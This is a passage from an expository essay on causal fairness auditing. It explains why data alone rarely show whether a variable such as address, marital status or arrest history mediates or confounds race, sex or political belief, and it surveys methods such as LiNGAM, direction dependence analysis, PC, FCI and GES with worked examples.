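One reply is that a causal question can make sense even when nobody could carry out the intervention. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, gave this answer to earlier critics of modularity, Nancy Cartwright and James Heckman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the problem is conceptual. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, whose behaviour reveals little about water.

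A better reply, at least for audits, is that changing one person's file does not change a social category. An experimenter can send an employer two applications that are identical except for self-reported race. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions this as an example of what researchers have considered a well-defined intervention. Such an experiment does not change the reputation of maths as masculine. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can vary a constitutive feature for an individual, for example by telling a decision-maker that a particular Catholic rejects papal infallibility. They deny that the result isolates the effect of Catholicism as a social category, but an auditor may only need to know how this employer treats these applicants.

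Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is stronger against equalising neighbourhoods across a whole population, which they explicitly criticise. If Black and white Americans had the same distribution of neighbourhoods and family incomes, race might mean something different, and we would have little reason to expect employers to treat it as they do now. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't offer a test for which features are constitutive, so an analyst with forty columns of data cannot tell which ones the objection covers.

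### Three hard cases

The table gives the label that follows from each view, and the conclusion about fairness that it supports.

| Case | No causes | Two-headed arrow | Equalising | Constitutive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood and race | Mediator: the neighbourhood gap is an effect of race, which the lender must justify | Confounder at birth, more plausibly a mediator in adulthood: spurious or indirect accordingly | No label needed: shows how much of the gap better neighbourhoods would close | Neither: deciding by neighbourhood may itself be racial discrimination |
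| Marital status and sex | Mediator: the whole income gap is causal | Mediator, apart from any link due to selection: the marriage part is indirect | No label needed: shows the gap left if equal shares of women and men were married | Neither: penalising wives may itself be sex discrimination |
| Being in arrest records | Effect of race, already held fixed: the labelling rule fails | Makes age and sex confounders: their part of the gap is spurious | Covers only people who were arrested: no verdict on policing | Neither: using the record may mean acting on race |

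Plečko and Bareinboim defend the two-headed arrow between race and location with the example of redlining, in which lenders reject applicants from certain areas and so exclude minorities. They make no claim about whether location affects race or race affects location. For a current address, this seems too cautious. If landlords and banks have kept someone out of a neighbourhood because of their race, then race has influenced their address, so the address can't be a confounder. The address where someone was born is different, because their parents' race may have influenced both that address and their own race. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* draws the same distinction for socio-economic position, which may be a confounder at birth but is often a mediator by adulthood.

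A column called "zip code" usually holds the current address, so it is better to treat it as a mediator by default. A lender then could not dismiss the neighbourhood gap as spurious and, according to Binkyte and colleagues, could not normally justify it either.

**Marital status and sex.** Household relationship is hard to justify as a confounder under any version of the two-headed arrow, though Berarducci and colleagues treat it as one in the Adult data. No shared history is likely to link someone's sex at conception with a marriage decades later. Selection could link them, because a table of people in paid work leaves out anyone who gave up work on marrying, and in many places those have mostly been women. But that link would come from who is in the table, and it wouldn't show that women and men receive equal treatment.

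The equalising view also has a problem here. People with good incomes may find it easier to marry, so the effect of income on marriage may explain part of the association between the two.

Under the constitutive view, this is the clearest of the three cases, because a wife is by definition a married woman. Recoding husbands and wives as "married" removes the definitional link to sex but not the expectations about married women. If an employer passes over wives because it expects them to quit, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument suggests that the employer is acting on what it means to be a woman, so calling the effect indirect would understate the problem.

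**Being in arrest records.** Everyone in a table of arrests was arrested, so the table has no column for it. Khademi and colleagues analyse a similar table, New York police records of people stopped in 2014. After weighting 7,593 records of men to balance 73 other features, they find that the odds of arrest were 1.31 times as high for men the police recorded as Black-Hispanic as for white men. When they match similar men instead, none of four matching methods finds a statistically significant difference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the matched estimates, which range from 1.05 to 1.38, also show higher odds for Black-Hispanic men.

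A bigger problem is that both analyses include only people the police had already stopped. Suppose a town has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, and 100 people in each group carry something illegal. The police stop all the carriers, plus 300 innocent Black people and 100 innocent white people, and arrest only the carriers. The arrest rate among those stopped is 100 in 400 for Black people and 100 in 200 for white people. From these records, the police would appear to favour Black people, even though they stopped three times as many innocent Black people as innocent white people.

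Being stopped is a collider on the path race → stop ← carrying → arrest. A two-headed arrow between race and the measured confounders can account for selection that depends on age, because the analyst can hold age fixed. But selection that depends on something missing from the table, such as what the police saw before the stop, creates a hidden link between race and arrest that the arrow can't account for and that the basic standard fairness model rules out.

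VanderWeele and Robinson likewise warn that racial disparities are harder to interpret in selected populations. For example, equalising prior offences among people already arrested would not show what would happen if the police arrested different people.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not discuss this case, but their reasoning extends to it. If heavier policing is part of what it means to be Black in a particular city, then a tool that counts past arrests is acting on race even without a column for race. They add that acting on race is not always wrongful, and that a moral theory is needed to decide when it is.

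## When data can separate a mediator from a confounder

An auditor who has decided what race or sex means still has to work out which columns are mediators and which are confounders. Knowing whether X influences a column V or V influences X would help a great deal, but a table with only X, V and Y can't show this.

Holding V fixed makes X and Y independent in both the chain X → V → Y and the fork X ← V → Y. Adding a direct arrow from X to Y, which is what an audit for disparate treatment looks for, removes this independence. The mediator graph and the confounder graph then imply no independences, so a conditional independence test cannot tell them apart.

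The reason is Bayes' rule. If V is a mediator, the probability of a record is P(x) P(v | x) P(y | x, v). If V is a confounder, it is P(v) P(x | v) P(y | x, v). The first two factors multiply to P(x, v) either way, so the two graphs fit any table equally well.

In the earlier example of military service, 80 of 100 conservatives and 40 of 100 liberals had served. Perhaps people form their politics first, and then 80% of conservatives and 40% of liberals enlist. Or 120 of the 200 may enlist first, and then two-thirds of the veterans and a quarter of the others become conservative. Either order produces 80 conservative veterans, 40 liberal veterans, 20 conservatives who never served and 60 liberals who never served. More records would measure these proportions more precisely but would not help show whether politics or service came first.

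### One number with two names

The same thing happens in linear regression. Let c be the coefficient of X when the analyst regresses Y on X alone, and let c′ and b be the coefficients of X and V when both are in the regression. Let a be the coefficient when the analyst regresses V on X. Then

Y = c′X + bV + e and V = aX + r,

where e and r are uncorrelated with X. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

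Y = (c′ + ab)X + (br + e).

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so c = c′ + ab. Adding V to the regression therefore changes the coefficient of X by c − c′ = ab.

The product ab is the indirect effect if V is a mediator, and the bias that adjustment removes if V is a confounder. For the employer who prefers veterans and ignores politics, a is −0.4 and b is 0.4, so ab is −0.16, which is the whole gap.

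MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*, concluded that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. They also adapted confidence interval methods for mediated effects to confounding. A significant ab therefore shows that V matters to the comparison, but not whether V is a mediator or a confounder.

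The size of the coefficients is not a reliable guide to the direction of an arrow. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) describes reviewers who ask psychologists to reverse an arrow, refit the model and see which version "wins". In the paper's example, X has a direct effect of 0.70 on Y and an indirect effect of only 0.04 through a mediator. Wrongly reversing the arrow between the mediator and Y raises the indirect effect to 0.65, and the model fits equally well. A reviewer who preferred the larger indirect effect would therefore choose the wrong model. Reversing the arrow between X and the mediator, which turns the mediator into a confounder, is even less informative. All the standardised coefficients stay the same, because a correlation has the same value in both directions.

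Cintron and Thoemmes also count how many graphs fit three mutually associated variables equally well. There are 6 if no hidden common causes exist, 25 if a hidden common cause can replace the arrow between any pair, and 109 if it can also exist alongside an arrow.

Auditors usually know that the decision Y came last. That leaves 12 of the 25 graphs, because there are three possible links between X and V, two between X and Y, and two between V and Y. X influences V in four of the 12, V influences X in another four, and a hidden cause links them in the remaining four. Deciding which of these is right requires information from outside the three columns.

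### A second cause of the column

One possibility is a variable W that influences V and has no other connection to X. Suppose the town has a draft lottery, and people with low numbers are more likely to serve.

If politics influences service, service is a collider between politics and the lottery. Suppose that half of 100 conservatives and half of 100 liberals draw low numbers. All 50 conservatives with low numbers serve, and 30 of the other 50 volunteer. Among the liberals, 30 of the 50 with low numbers serve, and 10 of the other 50 volunteer. The lottery is unrelated to politics in the whole group. Among veterans, however, 50 of the 80 with low numbers are conservative (62.5%), compared with 30 of the 40 with high numbers (75%). The share is higher among veterans with high numbers because they all volunteered, and conservatives volunteer more often than liberals.

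If service influences politics, the arrows run lottery → service → politics, and the pattern reverses. The same 80 people with low numbers and 40 with high numbers serve, and two-thirds of veterans become conservative whatever their number. Overall, 58% of people with low numbers are conservative, compared with 42% of people with high numbers, but there is no difference among veterans.

The two histories still match on politics, service and hiring, and differ only in the extra column. Cintron and Thoemmes call the first arrangement a "v-structure", meaning that two variables with no arrow between them both point into a third. Structure-learning algorithms chain together many tests for v-structures.

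One weakness of the test is that the analyst must know that W causes V and not the other way round. Suppose V is military service, and the analyst uses a veterans' discount card as W, mistaking it for a cause of service. If politics influenced service, the chain would be politics → service → card, so the card would be related to politics in the table as a whole but unrelated to it among veterans. A confounder would produce the same pattern, so the analyst would label service a confounder when it is a mediator.

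Hidden common causes are a more serious weakness. Suppose neither politics nor service influences the other, but growing up in a military family makes people both more conservative and more likely to enlist. If the table has no column for family, the path from the lottery to politics is lottery → service ← family → politics, with family unobserved. This path is closed at service, and holding service fixed opens it, as would also happen if politics influenced service. But service isn't an effect of politics here, so it cannot be a mediator.

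The standard fairness model allows for this kind of confounding with its dashed arrow between X and the confounders. The lottery test can identify a confounder that causes X, but it gives the same result for a mediator as for a confounder that shares a hidden cause with X. An algorithm that treats every v-structure of this kind as X → V will classify such confounders as mediators.

### A cause of the protected attribute

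A variable I that influences X, and is connected to V only through X, works better. One example is the canvasser's chance visit before an election, described earlier as an instrument. If politics influences service, the visit is related to service, and the relation disappears among people with the same politics. If service influences politics, politics is a collider between the visit and service, so the visit is unrelated to service overall but related to it among people with the same politics.

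A hidden common cause now gives the same pattern as a confounder that causes X, because the path visit → politics ← family → service is also closed at politics. Grouping the two cases together is right for a fairness audit, since V is a confounder in both, not a mediator.

| What links politics and service | Lottery number and politics | Canvasser's visit and service |
|---|---|---|
| Politics influences service | Unrelated overall, related among veterans | Related overall, unrelated among people with the same politics |
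| Service influences politics | Related overall, unrelated among veterans | Unrelated overall, related among people with the same politics |
| Military family influences both | Unrelated overall, related among veterans | Unrelated overall, related among people with the same politics |

With both extra columns, an analyst could tell all three cases apart in a very large sample, but in a smaller one the signal may be too weak. Suppose 60% of people who had a visit are liberal, compared with 40% of the rest. If politics influences service, 56% of the first group and 64% of the second will have served. The analyst would need about 600 people in each group to detect this 8-point difference four times out of five at the usual significance level, whereas about 25 in each group would be enough to detect the 40-point difference in service between conservatives and liberals. With 200 people in each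 group, the test would usually find no relation between the visit and service, and an analyst who concluded that there was none would wrongly rule out a mediator.

For race and sex, it is hard to find any suitable column. The earlier examples, parents' race and conception in a Chinese city under the one-child policy, also influence a child's schooling directly, so either would be related to almost any V by paths that don't go through X.

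### Time order

Dates are easier to find than instruments. A cause comes before its effect, so a column whose value was final before X cannot be a mediator, and one whose value was set after X cannot be a cause of X. Nearly every other column comes later when X is sex or race, but when X is political belief or religion, we need to know when people adopted their views, which few tables record.

Cintron and Thoemmes count how many of their 25 graphs remain as more of the time order becomes known. Knowing that X precedes V leaves 17, adding that X precedes Y leaves 12, and adding that V precedes Y leaves 8. In those eight graphs, each pair of variables has either a forward arrow or a hidden common cause, so V is an effect of X in four of them and not in the other four. Knowing the complete time order therefore does not settle V's label. Reducing the eight graphs to one, the ordinary mediation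 graph, also requires assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

The remaining uncertainty matters for variables such as age. If race is taken as fixed at conception, a child's date of birth comes months later, so a rule that treats every later column as an effect of race would wrongly classify age as a mediator.

Time order also makes the lottery test unnecessary for race and sex. The test can only show whether a military career changed a person's race, which was fixed at birth. It remains unclear whether race influenced the career or a hidden factor influenced both. Measuring a cause of X could resolve this, but race and sex rarely have a cause that can be measured.

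### Using the shape of the data

Conditional independence tests ask only whether variables are related. Another approach uses the shape of the relation, and it needs no extra column.

Suppose X is the roll of one die and V is the total when a second die is added. Regressing V on X leaves a residual, the part of V that the regression line does not predict. This residual is the second die minus its average, and it ranges from −2.5 to 2.5 whatever X is. Regressing X on V instead predicts that the first die is half the total. If the total is 12, the first die must be a 6, so the residual is 0. If the total is 7, the first die could be anything, so the residual ranges from −2.5 to 2.5. Least squares guarantees that this residual is uncorrelated with the total, but its spread depends on the total. Only the regression in the causal direction has a residual that is independent of the predictor.

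The algebra is similar for any linear effect V = aX + e in which e is independent of X. Regressing X on V with slope d leaves the residual

X − dV = (1 − ad)X − de.

Both V and this residual contain X and e. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable they share is normally distributed. So if X or e is not normal, the residual in the wrong direction depends on the predictor. If both are normal, the method cannot distinguish the two directions.

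A hidden common cause can make the residual depend on the predictor in both directions. For example, suppose X is the sum of the first and second of three dice, and V is the sum of the first and third. If X is 12, the first die was a 6, so V must be between 7 and 12. If X is 7, V can be anything from 2 to 12. The spread of V therefore depends on X, and by symmetry the spread of X depends on V. In principle, the shape of the data can therefore separate all three cases in the table above.

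LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), introduced by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues in 2006, extends this principle to many columns. It assumes that every column is a linear function of its parents plus an independent, non-normal error, and that no common cause of the columns is missing from the table. Under these assumptions, only one graph fits the data. One version looks for a column that could come first in the causal order by regressing every other column on it and checking that the residuals are all independent of it. It then subtracts that column's influence and repeats the search on the rest. The resulting order rules out V as a confounder if X comes before it, and as a mediator if X comes after it.

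### Direction dependence analysis

LiNGAM searches for a graph, whereas *Direction dependence analysis* (Wiedermann and Li, 2018) starts from a theory that x causes y and compares it with two rivals, that y causes x and that an unmeasured confounder links x and y. It uses three kinds of evidence.

The first kind of evidence is the distribution of the variables. Adding normal noise to a skewed cause produces a less skewed effect, and the ratio of the effect's skewness to the cause's is the cube of their correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the effect has one-eighth of the cause's skewness. The second is the distribution of the residuals, which should be closer to normal when the effect is regressed on the cause than when the cause is regressed on the effect. The third is whether the residuals are independent of the predictor.

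A hidden confounder can make the first two kinds of evidence misleading. If neither variable affects the other but a skewed hidden cause has a correlation of 0.8 with x and 0.4 with y, then y again has one-eighth of the skewness of x. An analyst who looked only at skewness would conclude that x causes y. Wiedermann and Li therefore rely on the third kind to detect confounding. They recommend the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which in large samples detects any form of dependence between two variables. Simpler tests, such as correlating the predictor with the squared residual, detect only some forms.

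Under their rule, x causes y if the residual is independent of the predictor when y is regressed on x, but dependent on it when x is regressed on y. If the test finds dependence in both directions, or in neither, they conclude that there is a hidden confounder. Finding dependence in neither direction seems weak grounds for this conclusion. A confounder can make the variables too close to normal for the test to work, but a small sample or normally distributed data can produce the same result without one. A fairness audit that used this rule would then report a spurious effect without evidence for it.

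How strongly the variables are related matters too. For the test that correlates y with the squared residual in the wrong direction, Wiedermann and Li derive a covariance of ρ(1 − ρ²)² times the skewness of x, where ρ is the correlation between x and y. The covariance is largest when ρ is about 0.45 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Columns that are only weakly related to X are therefore the hardest to label, and a table with forty columns will usually have many of them.

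*One step at a time* (Shi, Fairchild and Wiedermann, 2026) applies the framework to labelling a third variable. Its two-step procedure uses the HSIC to distinguish mediators, confounders and colliders, and to recognise possible "M-bias", where V shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y, as in the earlier debating-club example.

It is easy to see why two steps can be enough, if X influences Y and all effects are linear with non-normal causes and errors. Comparing X with V, and then V with Y after adjusting for X, should give a different pair of answers for each role:

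| Role of V | Direction between X and V | Direction between V and Y, adjusting for X |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | X → V | V → Y |
| Collider | X → V | Y → V |
| Confounder that causes X | V → X | V → Y |
| Confounder that shares a hidden cause with X | Neither | V → Y |
| M-bias | Neither | Neither |

The first comparison cannot separate a mediator from a collider, because X influences both. The second can, because only a mediator influences Y.

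Shi and colleagues found that their procedure accurately recovered V's role in Monte Carlo simulations, which generate many artificial data sets from a known graph. This is good evidence that the procedure works when the data have the required form, but weaker evidence that it works on personnel files, where nobody knows the graph and few relations are exactly linear.

Curved relations don't rule out the approach. An additive-noise model, V = f(X) + e, allows f to be any function as long as e is independent of X, and a curve often makes the causal direction easier to identify. But *When Additive Noise Meets Unobserved Mediators* (2025) points to a problem with unmeasured steps between cause and effect. Suppose X influences a hidden variable M = X + e₁, and V = M² + e₂. Then

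V = X² + 2Xe₁ + e₁² + e₂.

The term 2Xe₁ grows with X, so the noise is no longer independent of X even in the causal direction. A test would show dependence in both directions, and an analyst would probably attribute this to a hidden common cause.

Unobserved mediators are common in fairness data. For example, a person's sex affects their occupation through years of encouragement, discouragement and school timetables that no employer records. If those steps combine nonlinearly, a test could mistake occupation for a confounder because sex influences it through so many stages. The same paper proposes a method called bivariate denoising diffusion to find the causal direction despite unobserved mediators. According to the paper, the only earlier two-variable method that addressed the problem had no guarantee of correctness and performed poorly in practice.

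### When X has only two values

Protected attributes in audits usually have two or a few values, but Wiedermann and Li require both variables in a comparison to be continuous. They allow categorical variables only as background influences that nothing else in the model causes. An analyst can therefore include sex only by assuming in advance that no other column influences it.

Running the test anyway, with a binary X and a continuous V such as weekly hours, means regressing V on X. The residuals are each person's distance from their group's average. They are independent of X only if the two groups' distributions of hours have exactly the same shape and differ only in their average, which is rare in real groups. If women's hours vary more than men's because more women work part time, the test rejects X → V, even though sex quite plausibly influences hours.

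Regressing X on V is also unreliable. At any given number of hours, X is either 0 or 1, so the residual has only two possible values, and both change with the prediction. The residual therefore depends on V whenever the prediction does, and with a large enough sample the test will always reject V → X, even if it is true. That leaves two possible results, X → V and a hidden common cause, and the second is likely whenever the spread of hours differs between the groups.

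Passing the test isn't conclusive either. Suppose V influences X, and the probability that X = 1 rises with V along an S-shaped logistic curve. If V's overall distribution is a mixture of two bell curves of equal width, V can follow exactly one of those curves when X = 0 and the other when X = 1. The residuals from regressing V on X are then independent of X, so the test wrongly supports the direction from X to V.

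If V is also binary, as military service is, there is no shape left to examine. Three numbers fully describe the table of X and V, such as the share of liberals and the rate of service in each group. A model with the opposite causal direction also has three numbers and can match any such table. *Direction of effects in categorical variables* (von Eye and Wiedermann, 2017) extends direction dependence to categorical data, but with two binary columns, choosing a direction requires a further assumption about how causes act.

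The comparison between V and Y remains the most usable. An analyst who accepts sex as a background variable can subtract its influence from working hours and salary, then test the direction of influence between the residuals. This could help show whether hours influence salary or the reverse, which separates a mediator from an effect of the outcome but not from a confounder. The test is unavailable when Y is only whether someone got the job.

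### Experiments

Randomising X removes every arrow into it, including those from hidden causes. Any column that then differs between the groups by more than chance would explain is an effect of X. Cintron and Thoemmes illustrate this with a 2021 study by Shuman and colleagues, in which participants read about randomly assigned types of protest, rated how constructively disruptive the protest was, and then said whether they supported concessions. Of the 109 graphs that fit the three variables before one considers the design, randomisation alone excludes 104.

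In all five remaining graphs, the type of protest influences the ratings. The graphs differ in how they relate the ratings to support for concessions, because nobody randomised either. If we assume that the ratings came first and influenced support, two graphs remain, one of which also includes a hidden common cause of ratings and support. An experiment on X can therefore show that V is an effect of X and still leave the size of the indirect effect uncertain.

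An auditor cannot randomise an applicant's sex or race, but sex is close to random at conception. Records that follow everyone born in a given year are therefore much better than a company's payroll for labelling columns as mediators or confounders, because sex may have influenced the choices that put people on the payroll.

Experiments with paired job applications randomise only the employer's belief about the applicant's protected attribute, which cannot affect the qualifications listed. Such a study can measure direct discrimination by the employer, but it provides no evidence on whether education is a mediator or a confounder among real applicants, whose schools and families could have treated them differently because of the attribute long before they applied.

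An experiment to identify a mediator has to be run at the point where the mediator's value is determined. For current address, an auditor could send enquiries to landlords under randomly assigned names that suggest different races, and count the offers of a viewing. If the offers differ by suggested race, perceived race affects where people can live, and the auditor has evidence for labelling address a mediator. If they don't differ, address may still be a mediator, because banks, estate agents and neighbours also influence where people live.

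## Learning the whole causal graph and reading the roles from it

Three columns are not enough to tell whether V is a mediator or a confounder, but adding a fourth, such as the draft lottery, sometimes is. A structure-learning algorithm searches the whole table for columns that help in this way. There are 29,281 possible causal graphs for five columns and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. This is one reason *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) advises against specifying graphs by hand.

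### PC on a five-column table

The PC algorithm takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. It uses conditional independence tests and assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

Suppose an employer ignores politics. The table has columns for belief, selection, socio-economic status, community service, and whether the applicant gets a party newsletter that the employer never sees. In the true graph, status influences belief and selection, belief influences service and the newsletter, and service influences selection. If every test gives the right answer, PC works like this:

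1. Draw a line between every pair of columns, which makes ten lines.
2. Test each pair with nothing held fixed, and delete the line if the two columns are unrelated. Here all ten pairs are related, so every line stays.
3. Test again with one other column held fixed. Given belief, the columns for status, service and the newsletter are unrelated to one another, and the newsletter is unrelated to selection. Four lines go.
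4. Test again with two columns held fixed. Belief and selection are unrelated given status and service, so a fifth line goes. No column now has enough neighbours for a test with three held fixed.
5. Find the colliders. Status and service have no line between them but share selection as a neighbour. They became unrelated with only belief held fixed. If selection were the middle of a chain or fork, PC would have had to hold it fixed too, so it must be a collider: status → selection ← service.
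6. Turn any remaining line into an arrow if the opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that step 5 ruled out. Here this step adds nothing.

PC therefore finds two arrows into selection and leaves three undirected lines, joining belief to status, service and the newsletter. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same lines and the same colliders between columns that are not joined to each other. Belief is not a collider, so at most one of the three lines can point into it, which leaves four possible graphs.

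| Cause of belief | Status | Service | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status (the truth) | confounder | mediator | side effect of belief |
| Service | mediator | confounder | side effect of belief |
| Newsletter | mediator | mediator | instrument |
| None | mediator | mediator | side effect of belief |

Belief influences selection in all four graphs, and at least one of status and service is a mediator, but the data cannot show which.

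If the employer also penalised liberals, the line between belief and selection would remain, and step 6 would give it a direction. If selection caused belief, status and service would also have to cause belief to avoid a loop, and belief would then be a collider, so the arrow must run from belief to selection. An audit could therefore find direct discrimination in this table without determining which variables are mediators and which are confounders.

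The example is favourable because status does not influence service. In practice, well-off people may have more time to volunteer. Adding an arrow from status to service joins those two columns, so selection is no longer a collider between unjoined columns. With that arrow added, PC would leave all six lines undirected if the employer ignored politics.

### Hidden causes and scores

FCI (fast causal inference) extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. It runs extra tests because a hidden cause can keep two columns associated no matter which neighbours the analyst holds fixed. Its graphs also use more kinds of mark at the ends of lines. An arrowhead at a column means the column does not cause the one at the other end, a tail means it does, and a circle means the tests leave the question open. A line with arrowheads at both ends indicates a hidden common cause.

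In the hiring table, FCI would put circles at both ends of each of the three lines from belief. Status and belief might share a hidden cause, as the standard fairness model allows, but so might service and belief. Even with such hidden causes, belief cannot be a collider, so it still influences selection through status, service or both.

GES (greedy equivalence search), which David Chickering published in 2002, replaces the tests with a score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a graph for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter:

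score = log-likelihood − ½ k ln n,

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of records. GES starts with no arrows, adds whichever one improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes arrows in the same way. In a linear model with 1,000 records, an extra arrow has to make the data about 32 times as probable to pay for itself.

GES gives all graphs in an equivalence class the same score, so in a large enough sample it would leave the same three lines undirected as PC. Choosing among the four graphs requires outside knowledge or an assumption about how the data are distributed, such as LiNGAM's.

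### Definite and possible roles

A role is certain if it is the same in every graph that the algorithm cannot rule out. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) call a column a definite descendant of X if X influences it in all of those graphs, a definite non-descendant if X influences it in none, and a possible descendant otherwise. A column is certainly a mediator if it is a definite descendant of X and a definite ancestor of Y. It is certainly a confounder only if it is a definite non-descendant of X and lies on a backdoor path in every graph.

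By this standard, the hiring table has no certain mediator or confounder, because status and service are definite ancestors of selection but only possible descendants of belief. Such uncertainty isn't unusual. In Zuo and colleagues' illustrative random graph of ten columns, the protected attribute has three definite non-descendants, five possible descendants and no definite descendants, even after they supply the direction of one arrow.

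Listing every graph soon becomes impractical, so Zuo and colleagues prove a shortcut. It uses paths from X to a column V that could run forwards all the way and contain no shortcuts, meaning that no two columns on the path have a line between them unless they are next to each other. The columns that come directly after X on these paths form the critical set. V is a definite descendant of X if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

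- X already has an arrow into a member of the critical set.
- Two members of the critical set have no line between them.

The second condition works because two non-adjacent neighbours cannot both point into X without making it a collider. So at least one arrow must leave X, and the rest of that path must then point towards V. If the critical set is empty, V is a definite non-descendant.

For belief and selection, the critical set consists of status and service. No edge connects these two, so selection is a definite descendant of belief. If status influenced service, an edge would connect them and both could be causes of belief. Selection would then be only a possible descendant of belief, even if the analyst knew that selection came last.

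In the terminology of *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (Zheng, Liu and He, 2024), belief is an implicit cause of selection in the original table. It is a cause in every graph, but no single causal path appears in all of them. For a fairness audit, belief definitely affects selection, but the split between indirect and spurious effects remains unknown.

### What the uncertainty costs a predictor

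Zuo and colleagues developed the criterion to build predictors that satisfy counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. A predictor that uses only non-descendants of X satisfies it. Their stricter predictor, Fair, uses only definite non-descendants. FairRelax also uses possible descendants, which can improve accuracy but may allow X some influence on the prediction.

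They tested both on 100 random linear graphs of each size, with 1,000 records per graph. Unfairness is the average change in a person's prediction when X changes. The table gives their results for data with ten columns, first using the true equivalence class and then using one that GES learned from the data.

| Predictor | Unfairness, true class | Error, true class | Unfairness, learned class | Error, learned class |
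|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
| All except X | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Fair | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |
| True non-descendants | 0.000 | 1.065 | 0.000 | 1.079 |

Removing X alone eliminates less than a third of the unfairness. With the true class, both new predictors eliminate much more, but they lose considerable accuracy.

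In practice, an analyst has to learn the class of graphs from data, and the results are then weaker. Zuo and colleagues see little difference for FairRelax, but its unfairness more than triples. Fair loses its guarantee and does hardly better than FairRelax. This suggests that most of the remaining unfairness comes from columns wrongly classed as definite non-descendants, rather than those marked as uncertain. "Definite" means only that all the graphs in the learned class agree, so the label can be wrong if the class is wrong.

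### Assuming that X has no causes

Zuo and colleagues also prove that if X has no causes, every column is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of X. In that case, every line at X becomes an arrow leaving X. Suppose a path begins X → A and continues with an undirected line between A and B, where X and B are unjoined. An arrow from B to A would make A a collider, which the algorithm has already ruled out, so the arrow must run from A to B. The same argument orients the rest of the path. The fair predictor therefore uses the same columns as it would if the analyst knew the true graph.

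This result is useful when the assumption is true. In the hiring table the assumption is false, and it turns the line between status and belief into belief → status. This makes status, the only confounder in the table, appear to be a mediator.

The assumption would have the same effect on any directed cause of X. The method also rules out hidden common causes, so no backdoor paths remain and there can be no confounders. The algorithm therefore labels a column a mediator rather than a confounder because the assumption left no other option, not because it learned the difference from the data.

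If an analyst assumes that X has no causes, as some do for race and sex, then every column associated with X is a descendant of X. The analyst could find these descendants without a graph by testing each column for association with X, but a graph would still help separate mediators from descendants that don't affect Y.

Zuo and colleagues apply the assumption to sex in the records of 395 school pupils. In the graph from GES, four of the about thirty columns are descendants of sex: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. A model with all columns has a measured unfairness of 0.761 and an error of 3.49. Leaving out the four descendants reduces the unfairness to zero and raises the error only to 3.51.

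The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the counterfactual pupils were generated from a graph in the same learned class, and any predictor that avoids the descendants of sex in that graph must score zero. The sample is also small. With 395 records and the standard penalty, GES tends to leave out an arrow if the partial correlation is below about 0.12, so the graph could easily be missing weaker effects of sex.

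### Tiers and forbidden arrows

Analysts often know something weaker than that X has no causes. They may know when each column took its value, and can then sort the columns into tiers by time and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. In the hiring table, they only need to know that status dates from childhood and belief from adulthood. The line between them becomes status → belief, and since belief is not a collider, its other two lines must point away from it. Every column's role can then be read from the graph, and this time the roles are correct.

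Zheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge an analyst may have: that one column directly causes another, that it does not cause another even indirectly, or that it causes another by some route. The first two can be drawn as arrows, after which the algorithm reapplies its orientation rules. The third is harder to use. Knowing that belief influences selection by some route, for example, implies only that belief influences status, service, or both.

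FairRelax becomes fairer as it is given the directions of more of the undirected lines in the causal graph. In simulations with ten columns, Zuo and colleagues supplied the true direction of 10%, 30%, 60% and then all of these lines, and unfairness was 0.075, 0.023, 0.018 and zero, respectively. They did not test FairRelax with some of the supplied directions wrong.

Valério and colleagues use such rules to audit existing classifiers. They resample the records up to 100 times, use BOSS (best order score search) to learn a class of graphs from each resample, and list every graph in each class. Like GES, BOSS uses a score, but it searches over orderings of the columns. For each graph, they calculate how many of the classifier's decisions would switch if people's protected attribute were different, and they report the average and the range.

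One simulation used three columns, a protected attribute and two others, to measure what share of a logistic regression's negative decisions became positive. With no rules about the causal graph, the average was 20.5%, with an interval from 0 to 60%. Placing the protected attribute first raised the average to 57.9%, with an interval from 50% to 67%. Replacing that rule with one that forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of the other columns lowered the average to 0.4%, with an interval from 0 to 7%. Both rules made the interval much narrower, but they support opposite verdicts. The interval measures how much the results vary among graphs that obey the rules, so it can be narrow even when a rule is wrong.

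The same thing happens with the Adult data. Without rules, Valério and colleagues find little sign of discrimination but a lot of uncertainty. They then put sex, race, age and native country in a first tier, put everything else in a second, and forbid all links within the first tier. With these rules, they find with high confidence that the classifiers are unfair to women. Berarducci and colleagues treat household relationship as a confounder, which these rules would not allow.

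For the COMPAS records from Florida, the first tier contains race, age and sex, again with no links between them. But Plečko and Bareinboim found in their tests that race was associated with both age and sex in records from the same county. Forbidding those links makes the task easier by ruling out associations that are probably present.

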